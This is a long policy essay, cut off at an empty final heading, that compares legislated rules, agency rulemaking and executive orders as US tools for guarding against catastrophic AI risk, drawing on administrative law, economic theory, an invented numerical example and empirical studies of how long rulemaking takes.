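# Legislated Rules and Executive Discretion in Reducing Catastrophic AI Risk

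## The question and the legal powers being compared

Governments can guard against catastrophic harm from artificial intelligence (AI) in two broad ways. They can set requirements in advance through laws and the public rules that agencies write under them, which usually takes years. Or they can leave the decision to an official, who issues an order when the danger appears and can have it in force within days or sometimes hours. Suppose a company's own tests show that its newest model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. The company knows what it must do if a law already covers the case. Otherwise, someone in government has to decide whether to stop the model, on what authority and for how long.

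People who take the danger seriously disagree about how to prepare for it. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, urged safety advocates to accept imperfect bills because four years is "an eternity in the world of AI" and the likely alternative to a decent law was no law. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also want a statute, but one that frees its agency from ordinary procedure, which they think is far too slow to keep up with new models. The National AI Advisory Committee's *Rationales, Mechanisms, and Challenges to Regulating AI* describes why fixed rules are hard to write. Drafters must define AI, find a way to measure the property they want to regulate when few agreed measures exist, and hope that the definition outlives the current technology.

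### Terms and yardsticks

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of critical infrastructure, or loss of human control over AI systems. Legislators who want to act on it have to set a numerical threshold. The June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act covered disasters that kill over 100 people or do over $1 billion in damage. That threshold is low compared with the harm from a pandemic, but a court could apply it. The bill targeted frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

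Discretion is an official's power to decide case by case, without a rule that fixes the answer in advance. An official who may refuse an export licence whenever she thinks national security requires it has a lot of discretion, while a clerk who must grant the licence once the form is complete has none.

Four measures allow a comparison. One is response time, the number of days from the first credible sign of a threat to a binding measure against it, though people may disagree about whether that first sign was a warning in a research paper, a failed safety test or the first injury. An official who stops everything would score well on speed alone, so the comparison must also count false stops, which are restrictions on things that did not pose the feared danger.

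Predictability is how well those affected can tell in advance what the government will require, and how long a requirement lasts. Days of notice and the number of later changes measure it. The tariffs that President Trump imposed in 2025 under an emergency statute are an example of very low predictability. According to the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the President raised one rate on Chinese goods from 34% to 84% less than a week after setting it, and to 125% the next day.

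Capture is the steering of public decisions towards the interests of the regulated industry or of some firms within it. It is harder to measure because nobody records favours as such. Researchers can compare a draft rule with the final text and examine whose comments led to changes, or count meetings between officials and companies. An order that officials prepare in private leaves fewer such traces, so finding no evidence of capture may only mean that few records exist. A benefit to large firms does not prove capture either, since a strict licensing rule might both protect the public and shut out small competitors.

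Legitimacy combines lawful authority for a decision with acceptance by those who must live under it. Court rulings provide evidence about lawful authority, while surveys and compliance provide evidence about acceptance. A decision can have one without the other, since a popular order may be unlawful.

### From statute to single order

The strongest models come mostly from US companies, so US federal law matters most here. The table lists federal legal instruments roughly from slowest to fastest. Guidance can appear as quickly as an executive order, though, and the times in the lower rows vary widely.

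| Instrument | Who decides | Procedure | Usual time | What a court can review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress and the President | Votes in both houses, then signature (or an override of a veto) | Often years | Whether it violates the Constitution |
| Notice-and-comment rule | Agency, under a statute | Published proposal, public comments, final rule with reasons | One to four years | Authority, procedure, reasons and evidence |
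| Rule under the good-cause exception | Agency, under a statute | Written finding that comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest | Weeks to months | The same, plus the finding itself |
| Guidance | Agency | No duty to invite comment | Days to months | Chiefly whether it is really a binding rule |
| Executive order | President | Internal legal review, then signature | Days to weeks | Whether a statute or the Constitution authorizes it |
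| Company-specific order | Official with power under a statute | Varies; sometimes only a letter | Hours to days | Varies; constitutional claims remain |

Agencies ordinarily bind the public through notice-and-comment rulemaking. The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025) describes the steps under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a proposed rule and its legal basis, accepts written comments, considers them, and issues a final rule with a statement of its purpose. The rule normally takes effect at least thirty days later. Some judges think the comments give rules legitimacy because they give the public a say in what unelected officials decide.

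According to Mark and Scher, a White House office may take up to 90 days to review the draft of a significant rule. Public comment takes another 30 to 60 days, or as many as 180 for a complex rule, and a second White House review can take up to 90 more. On an ordinary schedule, these stages add up to about seven or eight months, not counting research and drafting. Estimates for the whole process vary. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports a finding by the advocacy group Public Citizen that an economically significant rule takes about 2.5 years from its first listing on the government's agenda, and almost four at the Environmental Protection Agency. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* puts the median at 401 days, leaving out litigation. The estimates differ partly because Public Citizen's figure covers only the costliest rules, and partly because a median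 gives little weight to the few rules that take a decade. A rule on frontier models would almost certainly be among the costly ones, so the longer estimate is the better guide.

An agency that must act quickly can invoke the good-cause exception. The Justice Department's 1947 manual on the Act gave the example of an air-accident investigation that shows new safety rules are needed immediately. Courts read the exception narrowly and expect evidence. The Congressional Research Service cites cases on each side. Judges let the Federal Aviation Administration skip comment on helicopter rules after seven fatal accidents in nine months, and the Supreme Court accepted an emergency COVID-19 vaccination rule that had taken two months to prepare. But courts have rejected "speculation" without support in the agency's record, as well as claims of urgency from agencies that had waited six months or more.

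Judges ask for a specific showing, which is hard to make for a danger that has not yet materialized. A test in which a model gave working help with a pathogen would probably count, but a general worry about the pace of AI progress probably would not. Courts give agencies somewhat more room in security cases. Mark and Scher cite a ruling that upheld 2003 rules for revoking the certificates of pilots whom the government considered security risks, even though the rules came more than a year after the September 11 attacks.

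Agencies often use the exception. Between 2003 and 2010 they issued about 35% of major rules without a prior proposal, and cited good cause for roughly three-quarters of those. In *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026) cite a count showing that agencies did the same for about 31% of all final rules in the first half-year or so of that administration. The two counts cover different sets of rules, but they don't suggest a jump in frequency. Hart-Curran and Kranz object more to the breadth of the exceptions agencies now claim, and to the fact that many such rules bind before any court can review them.

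Many rules of this kind are "interim final" rules, which take effect on publication and invite comments afterwards. They often remain in place without being finalized. One analysis cited by the Congressional Research Service found that agencies never issued the promised final version for 69% of interim rules under President Obama and 82% in President Trump's first term.

Two other exemptions from notice and comment matter for AI. The first covers rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function, and Mark and Scher think AI rules could qualify. In 2026, however, a federal district court rejected a broad reading of the foreign affairs exemption in an immigration case, and the government has appealed. The second covers guidance, which has no force of law. An agency can use guidance to tell companies how it reads a statute or what it plans to enforce. Companies can refuse to follow it,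 though they may comply for fear of what the agency might do next.

An executive order directs the executive branch. It can bind a private company only if a statute or the Constitution gives the President power over that company's conduct. One of the fastest powers is the Commerce Department's "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence to export something and takes effect at once. The department used such a letter against Anthropic in June 2026. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from most ordinary grounds for court review. The company can still argue that the official exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, including its protection of speech. Mark and Scher expect that protection to cover a model's algorithms but probably not its weights, the numbers that training produces.

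### Whose discretion, and how much

Agency discretion differs from presidential discretion, even though the President can remove most agency heads at will. An agency must give reasons for a rule, and a court can strike the rule down if those reasons are arbitrary or ignore the evidence. The President is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act, as the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), so an executive order requires no proposal, comments or published record.

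Because executive orders are easy to issue, they are also easy to revoke. An agency that wants to repeal a rule must normally go through the whole rulemaking procedure again, while a President can revoke a predecessor's order by signing a new one. President Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI, Executive Order 14110, in January 2025.

Both kinds of discretion usually depend on a statute. Biden's order relied partly on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Mark and Scher read as a power to secure supplies for defence, not to keep products off the market. No court tested the point, because nobody challenged the order before Trump rescinded it. The contrast between law and discretion is therefore less sharp than it first appears, since a statute can itself grant discretion. Congress could pass a law forbidding the release of any model that exceeds a stated danger threshold on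 a stated test, which would leave officials little to decide. It could also pass a law letting the Secretary of Commerce restrict any model that threatens national security, which would settle little beyond who decides.

A standing emergency power falls between legislated rules and executive discretion. Congress writes it into a statute before a crisis, and a named official can use it when stated conditions are met. The Federal Reserve's authority to lend in an emergency is the best-known example. Congress can add a sunset clause, which ends a power or rule on a set date unless someone renews it. The practical choice is therefore how much of the trigger, the permitted measures and the duration to settle in advance, and who decides the rest.

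### What courts now allow

For forty years courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that deference, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They must still respect discretion that Congress has delegated, provided the agency stays within the limits of that discretion and reasons properly.

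The major questions doctrine goes further for decisions of great economic or political significance. An agency that claims the power to make such a decision must point to "clear congressional authorization", and vague or long-unused wording is not enough. The Court has used the doctrine to strike down the cancellation of student loans and a plan to shift power generation away from coal.

Mark and Scher have "no doubt" that government approval of AI models before release would raise a major question, and they conclude that Congress must legislate first. That seems right for a general licensing scheme, but it is less clear for emergency orders. In *Learning Resources*, the Court held 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 statute for threats from abroad, does not authorize tariffs. But only three justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine and wrote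 that it has no exception for emergencies. The other three relied on the ordinary meaning of the statute's words. In *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, Del Terzo (2026) therefore considers the doctrine's future far from settled.

The first tariff orders dated from February 2025. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs later that year but paused their own decisions, and the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) notes that the tariffs therefore stayed in effect until the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026. An unlawful order can thus remain in force for a year. In AI, that is long enough for a company to lose its place at the frontier or for a dangerous model to become obsolete.

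### Why the evidence is indirect

No AI system has yet caused mass death or anything comparable, so nobody can compare the number of disasters in countries that relied on detailed laws with the number in countries that relied on orders.

Waiting for more data would be of limited help. If one system of regulation leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and another leaves 2%, the probability of a decade without catastrophe is about 90% under the first and 82% under the second. Ten years without catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that a system carried the lower risk.

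The remaining evidence comes from analogies, proxies and near misses. Financial crises and pandemics show how officials use emergency powers under pressure, but a new AI capability may fail in less familiar ways than banks do. Proxies such as the length of a rulemaking or the share of orders that courts uphold are easy to measure, but their link to lives saved is a guess. Near misses, in which an AI system does something dangerous but causes little damage, most closely resemble the catastrophes in question, though it is rarely clear how bad they would have become if the government had done nothing.

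The historical record also skews the comparison, because legislatures tend to act after a disaster. Mark and Scher note that the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon, and passed its main financial reform only after the unemployment caused by the 2007–2009 recession had peaked. Most evidence about safety statutes therefore comes from how they perform against later disasters of the same kind, whereas with AI the first disaster may be the one that matters.

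## What theory predicts about rules and discretion

Theory can fill part of this gap, because we can reason about incentives without evidence from a past catastrophe. Economists and legal scholars have argued about rules and discretion for decades, mostly with central banks, wilderness and terrorism in mind. They reach different conclusions because they start from different assumptions about what officials know and want, and who is watching them. Those assumptions only partly hold for AI.

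### Why even a well-meaning official may need a rule

The best-known argument for rules applies even when officials are prompt, well informed and honest. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government that wants exactly what the public wants can still do badly if it is free to decide afresh each time. One of the paper's examples is a flood plain where, ideally, nobody would build. Once houses stand there, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build. The government ends up paying to defend houses that should not exist, although each of its decisions was the best available at the time. A law against building on the plain would have avoided the expense.

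The mathematics needs only two periods. The government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, the public responds with decisions x₁ and x₂, and S measures how well society does. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how the public responds. In the second period an official with discretion treats x₁ as settled and picks the π₂ that satisfies

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) = 0.

A government that could bind itself beforehand would add one more term to the left-hand side:

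(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

The first factor is the effect of expected future policy on what people do today, and the bracket is how much that change in behavior matters to society. Discretion does as well as a rule only if one of the two is zero, and neither is zero in the flood plain example. The same reasoning applies to inflation. If policymakers are free to create surprise inflation to cut unemployment, people come to expect it, and the result is higher inflation with no less unemployment.

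*"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey 2003) gives two conditions for the problem to arise: expectations about future policy must shape private decisions now, and those decisions must affect other people. Both plausibly hold for AI. A company that expects the government to spare any model that hospitals and banks already depend on has a reason to spread its model quickly, and outsiders bear much of the risk. Expectations can also discourage precautions. An AI company might run fewer tests for dangerous capabilities if it thinks an official will halt any model that fails one. Kydland and Prescott suspected that oil companies in the 1970s were holding back from new sources for a similar reason, the fear of future price controls. A rule that sets the consequence of a failed test in advance could reduce an AI company's fear of testing, unless the consequence is so harsh that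 companies avoid the tests anyway.

Even without a rule, officials who deal repeatedly with the same companies may keep their promises to build a reputation, so that the companies believe the next promise. Stokey shows that this works better when outsiders can see what the official did. The public can see whether a central bank keeps its promise to fix an exchange rate. If the bank promises slow growth of the money supply instead, the public can only infer its conduct from inflation, and sometimes loses faith in a bank that kept its word but had bad luck. The exchange rate can therefore be the better tool even if it controls inflation less precisely. By the same logic, officials who publish AI orders with reasons can earn trust that they could not earn through private letters. But dangerous models may appear too rarely for a reputation to form, and a new administration has to build its own.

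Stokey also argues for rules on the simpler ground that some officials are misguided, greedy or short-sighted. In Stokey's model, good and short-sighted governments take turns at random. A simple rule restrains the short-sighted ones a lot and the good ones only a little, so it is worth having once short-sighted governments are likely enough. For AI, this may be the stronger argument, because it also applies to an official who favours one company over another.

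Kydland and Prescott, who made the classic case for rules, assumed that policymakers understand the system they are trying to control and can write a suitable rule for it. They suggested that Congress legislate economic rules that take effect only after two years and are hard to change "in all but emergency situations". So even they made an exception for emergencies, and they left open who decides when one has begun.

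### When a rule is worth writing

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, asked when a rule saves enough to justify the cost of writing it. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, whereas a court or official settles the content of a standard afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Rules cost more to write because lawmakers must gather the relevant facts in advance, but standards cost more to use because every driver must guess what "reasonable" means and every court must decide it anew. If a rule costs F more to write than a standard and saves c in each case, it costs less overall once there are more than F/c cases. People are also more likely to comply when they can easily find out what the law requires.

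Critics often object that rules prohibit some harmless conduct and allow some harmful conduct. Kaplow points out that this objection applies to simple laws, not to laws whose content is set in advance. Lawmakers can write a detailed rule in advance if they have the information, and a judge can apply a standard crudely afterward.

Some AI dangers recur with every new model. A company may fail to protect the model's weights from thieves, skip a test or keep quiet about an accident. Rules suit these dangers much better than they suit one that appears once, in a form nobody described beforehand. Executive orders differ from Kaplow's standards in their timing, though. A court that decides after a catastrophe what would have been reasonable is too late to prevent it, and no company could pay for the damage. An official who stops a model decides after the model exists but, with luck, before anyone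 dies.

### Waiting to learn more

Early rules also have the disadvantage that legislators know less when they write them. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) explains why delay can be worthwhile, even at some loss, when knowledge is likely to improve. In its example, building on wilderness would destroy it permanently, while leaving it alone for now keeps both choices open.

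In an invented example, development will turn out to be worth either 10 or −8, with equal chances, and everyone will know which next year. Building now is worth 1 on average, while waiting and building only after good news is worth 5. The developer should wait unless the income from building a year early exceeds 4. Arrow and Fisher called the value of waiting "quasi-option value". It does not depend on risk aversion, since the calculation uses only averages.

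This argument supports delaying the step that nobody can undo. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot retrieve the copies, and no government can reverse mass death, but a government can lift a temporary hold on a model's release. So when the feared harm is irreversible, the argument supports holding back the release and regulating early, even though it may look like advice to put off regulating AI until people understand it better.

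Regulation can also cause permanent losses. The OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, notes that a policy may force firms to buy equipment with only one use, and they cannot recover the money if the policy proves mistaken. A long hold on a model might similarly bankrupt a small company. Regulators have to weigh a likely but modest permanent loss against an unlikely but enormous one, and the theory does not supply the probabilities. Under the theory, delay is useful only if someone learns something in the meantime. A sixty-day hold during which independent experts test a model could meet that condition, while an open-ended ban with no research programme would not.

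### Why legislators hand over decisions

Legislators can keep a decision for themselves by writing detailed law, or leave it to officials. In *Delegating Powers* (1999), the political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran explained this choice as a trade-off between expertise and control, because officials know more than legislators but may want something different.

In the simplest models of this kind, the outcome of a policy depends partly on a random factor with variance σ², which only the official observes. The official's preferred outcome differs from the legislators' by a distance d, and the legislators' loss is the square of the distance between the actual outcome and the one they prefer. They lose σ² on average if they choose the policy themselves and d² if they delegate, so they delegate when d² is smaller than σ². Legislators therefore grant more discretion when uncertainty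 is greater, and write more detailed statutes when they distrust the executive more.

Uncertainty about AI favours delegation only to the extent that the official knows more than the legislators. If AI companies hold most of the relevant knowledge, an official who has to ask them for it is not much better informed than a senator, and may come to share the companies' point of view. Delegation then adds the loss d² without removing much of σ². A government that employs its own testers is better placed to use discretion well.

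Legislators can also watch officials after delegating power to them. Ferejohn and Hills, in *Blank Checks, Insufficient Balances*, compare the procedures for agency rules to a fire alarm. Notice-and-comment requirements slow an agency down and publicize its plans, so objectors can alert the congressional committee in charge. Agencies anticipate this and stay close to what the committee will accept. Where legislators expect ideological conflict to make this oversight fail, they write tighter limits into the statute. An emergency order gives objectors no such warning, so legislators who distrust the executive have more reason to limit emergency powers than ordinary ones.

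### Who acts in a crisis

Once a crisis begins, legislators may have little choice but to delegate. In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009), Posner and Vermeule compare the US responses to the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the 2008 financial crisis, and contrast two accounts of how government works in a crisis. On the "Madisonian" view, named after James Madison, a framer of the US Constitution, the President needs clear authorization from Congress after public debate, and courts can review the President's actions. If there is no time for this, the President may act provisionally until Congress meets. The "Schmittian" view comes from Carl Schmitt, a Weimar-era German jurist who later joined the Nazi party. Schmitt thought that legislatures and courts "come too late" to a modern crisis, and that the executive inevitably deals with it. Posner and Vermeule adopt this account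 of institutions without most of Schmitt's wider philosophy.

They argue that legislators face a dilemma. Before a crisis, a law about an unknown future danger has no obvious winners or losers, so few people oppose it but nobody pushes it onto a crowded agenda. During the crisis, a body with hundreds of members, two chambers and many committees cannot keep up with events, so officials act first, usually under an old statute that Congress wrote for something else. President Franklin Roosevelt regulated banks in 1933 under a 1917 law on trading with the enemy. After September 11, the Bush administration pursued al Qaeda's money partly under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Congress had passed to restrain presidents.

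Congress legislates only after this, and according to Posner and Vermeule it grants the executive most, but not all, of what it asked for. In 2001 the White House wanted open-ended authority to prevent terrorism, but Congress limited the use of force to those connected with the attacks. It also added a sunset clause to the Patriot Act, which expanded police surveillance. An administration that fears delay more than Congress does must make such concessions. The courts act last, and the Supreme Court did not rule on the merits of the President's counterterrorism powers until 2004. Its decisions against the administration in 2006 and 2008 required more legal process but did not order anyone's release. Posner and Vermeule conclude that Congress and the courts have no workable alternative to trusting the executive to handle the crisis.

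This is mainly a claim about what happens, and it serves as advice only because there is little point in recommending what institutions cannot do. It rests chiefly on two crises under one president, both of which began with events everyone could see. The most worrying AI dangers may not become visible to the public until it is too late. Until they do, the theory predicts that Congress will do nothing and officials will improvise with whatever statutes they have. The Commerce Department's use of an export-control letter against Anthropic in June 2026 fits that pattern.

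In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), Posner and Vermeule extended the argument to ordinary times and added that public opinion, more than law, restrains presidents. Huq replied in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)* (2012) that law and politics work together. Huq recalls that in September 2008 the Treasury Secretary went down on one knee to ask the Speaker of the House for legislation, which suggests that law did constrain him. Congress also rejected many of Roosevelt's proposals in the middle of the Depression, and it used spending bills to stop President Obama from emptying the prison at Guantánamo Bay.

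Huq's examples show that Congress matters, but they are better evidence about money and legislation than about emergency orders. In 2008 the Treasury had to go to Congress because it needed funds that only Congress could grant. An order to stop an AI model costs the government very little, so Congress has less to withhold.

Ferejohn and Hills make an argument that applies more easily to AI. They say elections are a poor check on particular decisions because a voter has one vote every four years and sees little of what a president does. Law helps by giving a president's opponents something to agree on. In the 1980s, Democrats in Congress disagreed about the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but both hawks and doves could demand that President Reagan obey the Boland Amendment, which restricted aid to them. A statute that let officials hold back an AI model for at most thirty days would work the same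 way. People who disagreed about the model could still agree that holding it back any longer was illegal. Ferejohn and Hills concede that individual members of Congress gain little from defending its powers, especially against a president of their own party.

Vague exceptions need not favour the President. Posner and Vermeule treat phrases such as "good cause" as ways for the executive to escape the law. The Claremont Review of Books' *A review of The Executive Unbound* argues that such phrases have mostly strengthened the courts, which can choose how strictly to read them. But the 2025 tariffs stayed in force while the courts considered them, so the power to strike down an order is of limited use when the order's effects are over in weeks.

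Neither side shows that speed and prior authorization are incompatible. Ferejohn and Hills describe how the Roman Senate could ask the consuls, the republic's chief magistrates, to appoint a dictator for no more than six months. Rome appointed dictators over 90 times in about three centuries. After the office fell into disuse, the Senate adopted a looser emergency decree, which politicians may have used more often against their domestic enemies.

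### A worked example

An example can show how speed, accuracy and foresight trade off. All its inputs are invented, including the harm, which is in arbitrary units.

| Invented input | Discretion | Rule already in force |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly harm if nobody acts | 50 | 50 |
| Chance of dealing with a threat | Official is right half the time | Rule foresees 60% of threats and stops 80% of those |
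| Delay | 3 days of a 60-day window | None |
| Yearly cost of false stops | 5 (one stop) | 1 |

Suppose harm builds up evenly over the 60 days. Under discretion, half the threats do all their damage and the other half do three days' worth. The yearly loss is 50 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 3/60) + 5 = 31.25. The rule misses 40% of threats and fails to stop 20% of the rest, so the yearly loss is 50 × (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4) + 1 = 27.

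The rule produces a smaller loss than discretion. Even if the official acted instantly, the loss under discretion would be 30. Accuracy matters more than speed. If the official were right 60% of the time instead of 50%, the loss under discretion would fall to 26.5, which is less than the loss under the rule. If the official is right only 50% of the time, the rule produces the smaller loss as long as it foresees more than about 49% of threats.

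However, most of the rule's advantage comes from making fewer false stops. The rule prevents 48% of the harm, and the official prevents 47.5%. If the potential harm were so large that false stops hardly mattered, the rule would need to foresee about 59% of threats to do better than the official. The argument for rules based on avoiding unnecessary restrictions is therefore weaker for catastrophic risks than for ordinary ones.

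The comparison also changes if the rule does not exist yet. Suppose it takes three years to enact and nobody has any protection in the meantime. Losses reach 150 before the rule starts, against 93.75 under discretion over the same period. After that, losses are only 4.25 a year lower under the rule, so its total losses do not fall below those under discretion until about 16 years after drafting begins. They would never do so if the share of threats that the rule's drafters foresaw fell by five percentage points a year as the technology changed.

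Using discretion while legislators write the rule avoids a gap in protection. Over five years, three years of discretion followed by two of the rule lead to a total loss of 147.75, compared with 156.25 for discretion throughout and 204 for waiting unprotected for the rule. Officials could also keep their power after the rule takes effect, for the 40% of threats that legislators did not foresee. If they were as accurate as before and still made one false stop a year, the yearly loss would fall to 22.5. They would probably be less accurate about unfamiliar threats, but even being right just over a quarter of the time would justify the extra false stops.

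The example holds the potential harm at 50 under both systems, so it leaves out Kydland and Prescott's point. If companies took more risks because they expected officials to relent, raising the harm by a tenth, the loss under discretion would rise to about 33.9. The example also leaves out what officials might learn from three years of making such decisions.

For AI, the time it takes to enact a rule is the easiest of these inputs to estimate. Nobody knows the expected yearly harm, or what share of future threats a rule's drafters would foresee. Officials have judged too few dangerous models for anyone to measure how often they are right, and the loss from a false stop depends on what the model would have done if they had left it alone. The 60-day window may be the least realistic figure. Thieves can copy a model's weights in hours, in which case three days is too slow. If a company discovers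 a dangerous capability months before release, there is time for a much slower procedure.

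## Statistical studies of rulemaking, deadlines and emergency powers

Researchers have measured some of the quantities that have made-up values in the worked example. They have timed thousands of rulemakings, compared drugs approved in a hurry with other drugs, traced changes in draft rules to the people who asked for them, and tracked democracies during states of emergency. None of this work concerns AI, and nearly all of it is observational because nobody can randomly assign agencies or countries to a procedure. It is therefore often hard to separate the effect of speed or discretion from the effect of whatever led officials to choose it.

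### How long rules take

In the early 1990s legal scholars began to argue that courts, presidents and Congress had imposed so many demands on notice-and-comment rulemaking that it had "ossified". They said agencies took far too long to issue necessary rules or gave up on them. Mark and Scher's argument for freeing an AI agency from ordinary procedure depends on something like this claim.

In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) checked the thesis against the records of the Interior Department, which regulates matters from endangered species to mining on federal land. They searched the government's official journal for every proposal on which the department invited comment between 1950 and 1990, and matched each to its final rule. The search produced 2,792 proposals and 2,718 final rules. They then compared the years up to 1975 with the years afterwards, when the slowdown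 had supposedly set in.

The department issued over 50% more rules a year in the later period, and it finalized about 88% of its proposals, compared with 89% before. But it took longer to finish them. The share of rules it finished within 200 days of proposing them fell from about 80% to about 40%, and the time it needed to finish 90% of them rose from one year to about two. Yackee and Yackee still consider the evidence for ossification fairly weak, because critics had complained of rules that took five years, and only 17 of the department's rules took that long. Some of the extra time may also have gone into better explanations, since the average National Park Service proposal nearly tripled in length, from about 1,160 words to 3,200.

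The study's main weakness is that it measures time only from the publication of a proposal. Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that much of the work comes earlier. He cited a study of 90 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules, on which the agency had spent an average of four years before the proposal and 1.5 years after it. Pierce, a long-standing defender of the ossification claim, also objected that routine rules dominate the data, while the critics had in mind the hundred or so rules a year that have large economic effects. Yackee and Yackee acknowledge both limitations. Pierce's suggestion that most of the Interior rules took six to eight years in total is harder to accept. It applies the ratio from EPA air-pollution rules to a different department, and it assumes the rules took two years after the proposal, although most took less than one.

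Studies of more consequential rules find longer times. Medical Xpress (2014) reports on a study of the most important rules that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published between 2000 and 2012, which took a median of 7.3 years, including work before the proposal. Public Citizen's *Unsafe Delays* (2016) puts the average for economically significant rules completed in 2015 at 3.4 years, the highest in data going back to 1996. The average at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration was 12 years. The American Action Forum, a think tank critical of regulation, objected that Public Citizen had left out the fastest rules, which agencies finished before listing them as planned. It counted at least 22 such rules since 2005, but with roughly a hundred economically significant rules a year, adding them would hardly change the average.

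| Rules | What the clock covers | Time taken | Chief weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interior Department, 1976–1990 (Yackee and Yackee) | Proposal to final rule | 65% within one year, 90% within about two | Omits drafting; mostly routine rules |
| 90 EPA rules, cited by Pierce | Drafting to final rule | 5.5 years on average | One agency and one kind of pollution |
| Most important FDA rules, 2000–2012 (Medical Xpress) | Work before the proposal to final rule | Median of 7.3 years | One agency |
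| Economically significant rules completed in 2015 (Public Citizen) | First listing to final rule | 3.4 years on average | Omits rules finished before listing |

These times do not show that procedure causes the delay. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) studied all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that extra procedural requirements might speed rules up, though the effect faded or reversed as a proposal aged. One possible reason is that officials push hardest on the rules the White House cares about, which also face the most review. An earlier study of 150 EPA rules, described in The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012), found almost no link between White House review and how long a rule took overall. White House review typically takes about two and a half months, according to the Competitive Enterprise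 Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB*.

Some delay arises inside agencies. When Yackee and Yackee interviewed eleven Interior Department regulators in 2010, several blamed the department's own lawyers, who put lawsuits first and could leave a draft untouched for months or years. Court defeats may do less lasting damage than agencies fear. Yackee and Yackee cite a study of 61 cases between 1985 and 1995 in which the federal appeals court in Washington sent rules back to agencies. In all but five, the agencies rescued at least part of their policy.

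Johnson found in *Ossification's Demise?* that the EPA generally finalized rules within 1.5 to 2 years and that the most demanding procedures added little time. Johnson also warned that the agency may have looked quick because it avoided rulemaking on its most contentious subjects. All these studies share that problem, because they cannot measure how long a rule takes if the agency never proposes it. An AI agency that dropped its most disputed rule before proposing it would also look faster on average.

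The time saved by an exemption from notice and comment therefore depends on what agencies do in the years before a proposal. Pierce thinks they spend those years mainly on protecting the proposal from judges, who strike down final rules that the proposal did not foreshadow. An exemption could save years if Pierce is right, but only months if agencies spend the time gathering data and settling technical disputes, which an AI agency would have to do anyway. Pierce's example of efficient rulemaking is a board that Congress created in 1852 to stop steamboat boilers from exploding. The board had to follow almost no procedures, and no court could review its decisions. It took the necessary measures within five years, which is still a very long time in AI.

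### Rules without prior notice

The 35% figure for major rules issued without a prior proposal from 2003 to 2010 comes from *Federal Rulemaking* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. GAO auditors read a random sample of 1,338 final rules from 52 agencies. The share was higher for minor rules, at 44%, but many of those dealt with routine administration. An earlier audit found a share of 18% for major rules in 1997, although there were only 61 major rules that year.

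The auditors recorded agencies' reasons but did not judge them, so the 35% shows how often agencies used the exceptions but not whether they needed to. Congress was often responsible. For 84 of the 123 major rules that the auditors examined closely, agencies cited a statute that allowed or required them to skip the proposal, dictated what the rule must say, or set a deadline that left too little time.

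Skipping the proposal can also lower the quality of a rule. Agencies asked for comments after publication on 77 of the 123 rules, but for 26 of those 77 they neither answered the comments nor issued a follow-up rule. GAO found that when agencies did respond, they often improved the rule.

GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) extends the count to January 2025 and finds 128 such rules among 1,177 major ones, or 11%. The percentage isn't evidence that the practice has declined since 2010, because this count covers only interim final rules and "direct final" rules, which take effect unless someone objects. Agencies could evidently speed up in an emergency. They issued between three and ten of these rules a year from 2013 to 2019, then 45 in 2020 and 24 in 2021, and the number returned to about its earlier level from 2023.

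Agencies did less analysis when they hurried. Only 18 of the 55 rules issued in response to COVID-19 gave information on economic effects, compared with 38 of 41 interim rules from before the emergency. Thirty of the pandemic rules set terms for a single small-business loan programme. Companies rarely sue to stop a government from lending to them, so these rules are a poor guide to how fast an agency could impose a restriction that a company would fight.

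The audit ends just as the second Trump administration begins. The later 31% figure that Hart-Curran and Kranz cite comes from the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Access Denied* (2025) and covers only six agencies. The group, which opposes the administration's environmental policies, counted 182 rules without ordinary notice and comment among 591 final rules between January and July 2025. Agencies claimed good cause for nearly two-thirds of the 182 and gave no reason for a quarter. Many of these rules withdrew or delayed existing protections. Agencies can thus use the quick route to remove safety requirements as easily as to impose them, which is a reason for caution about giving an AI agency a general exemption.

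### Deadlines and haste

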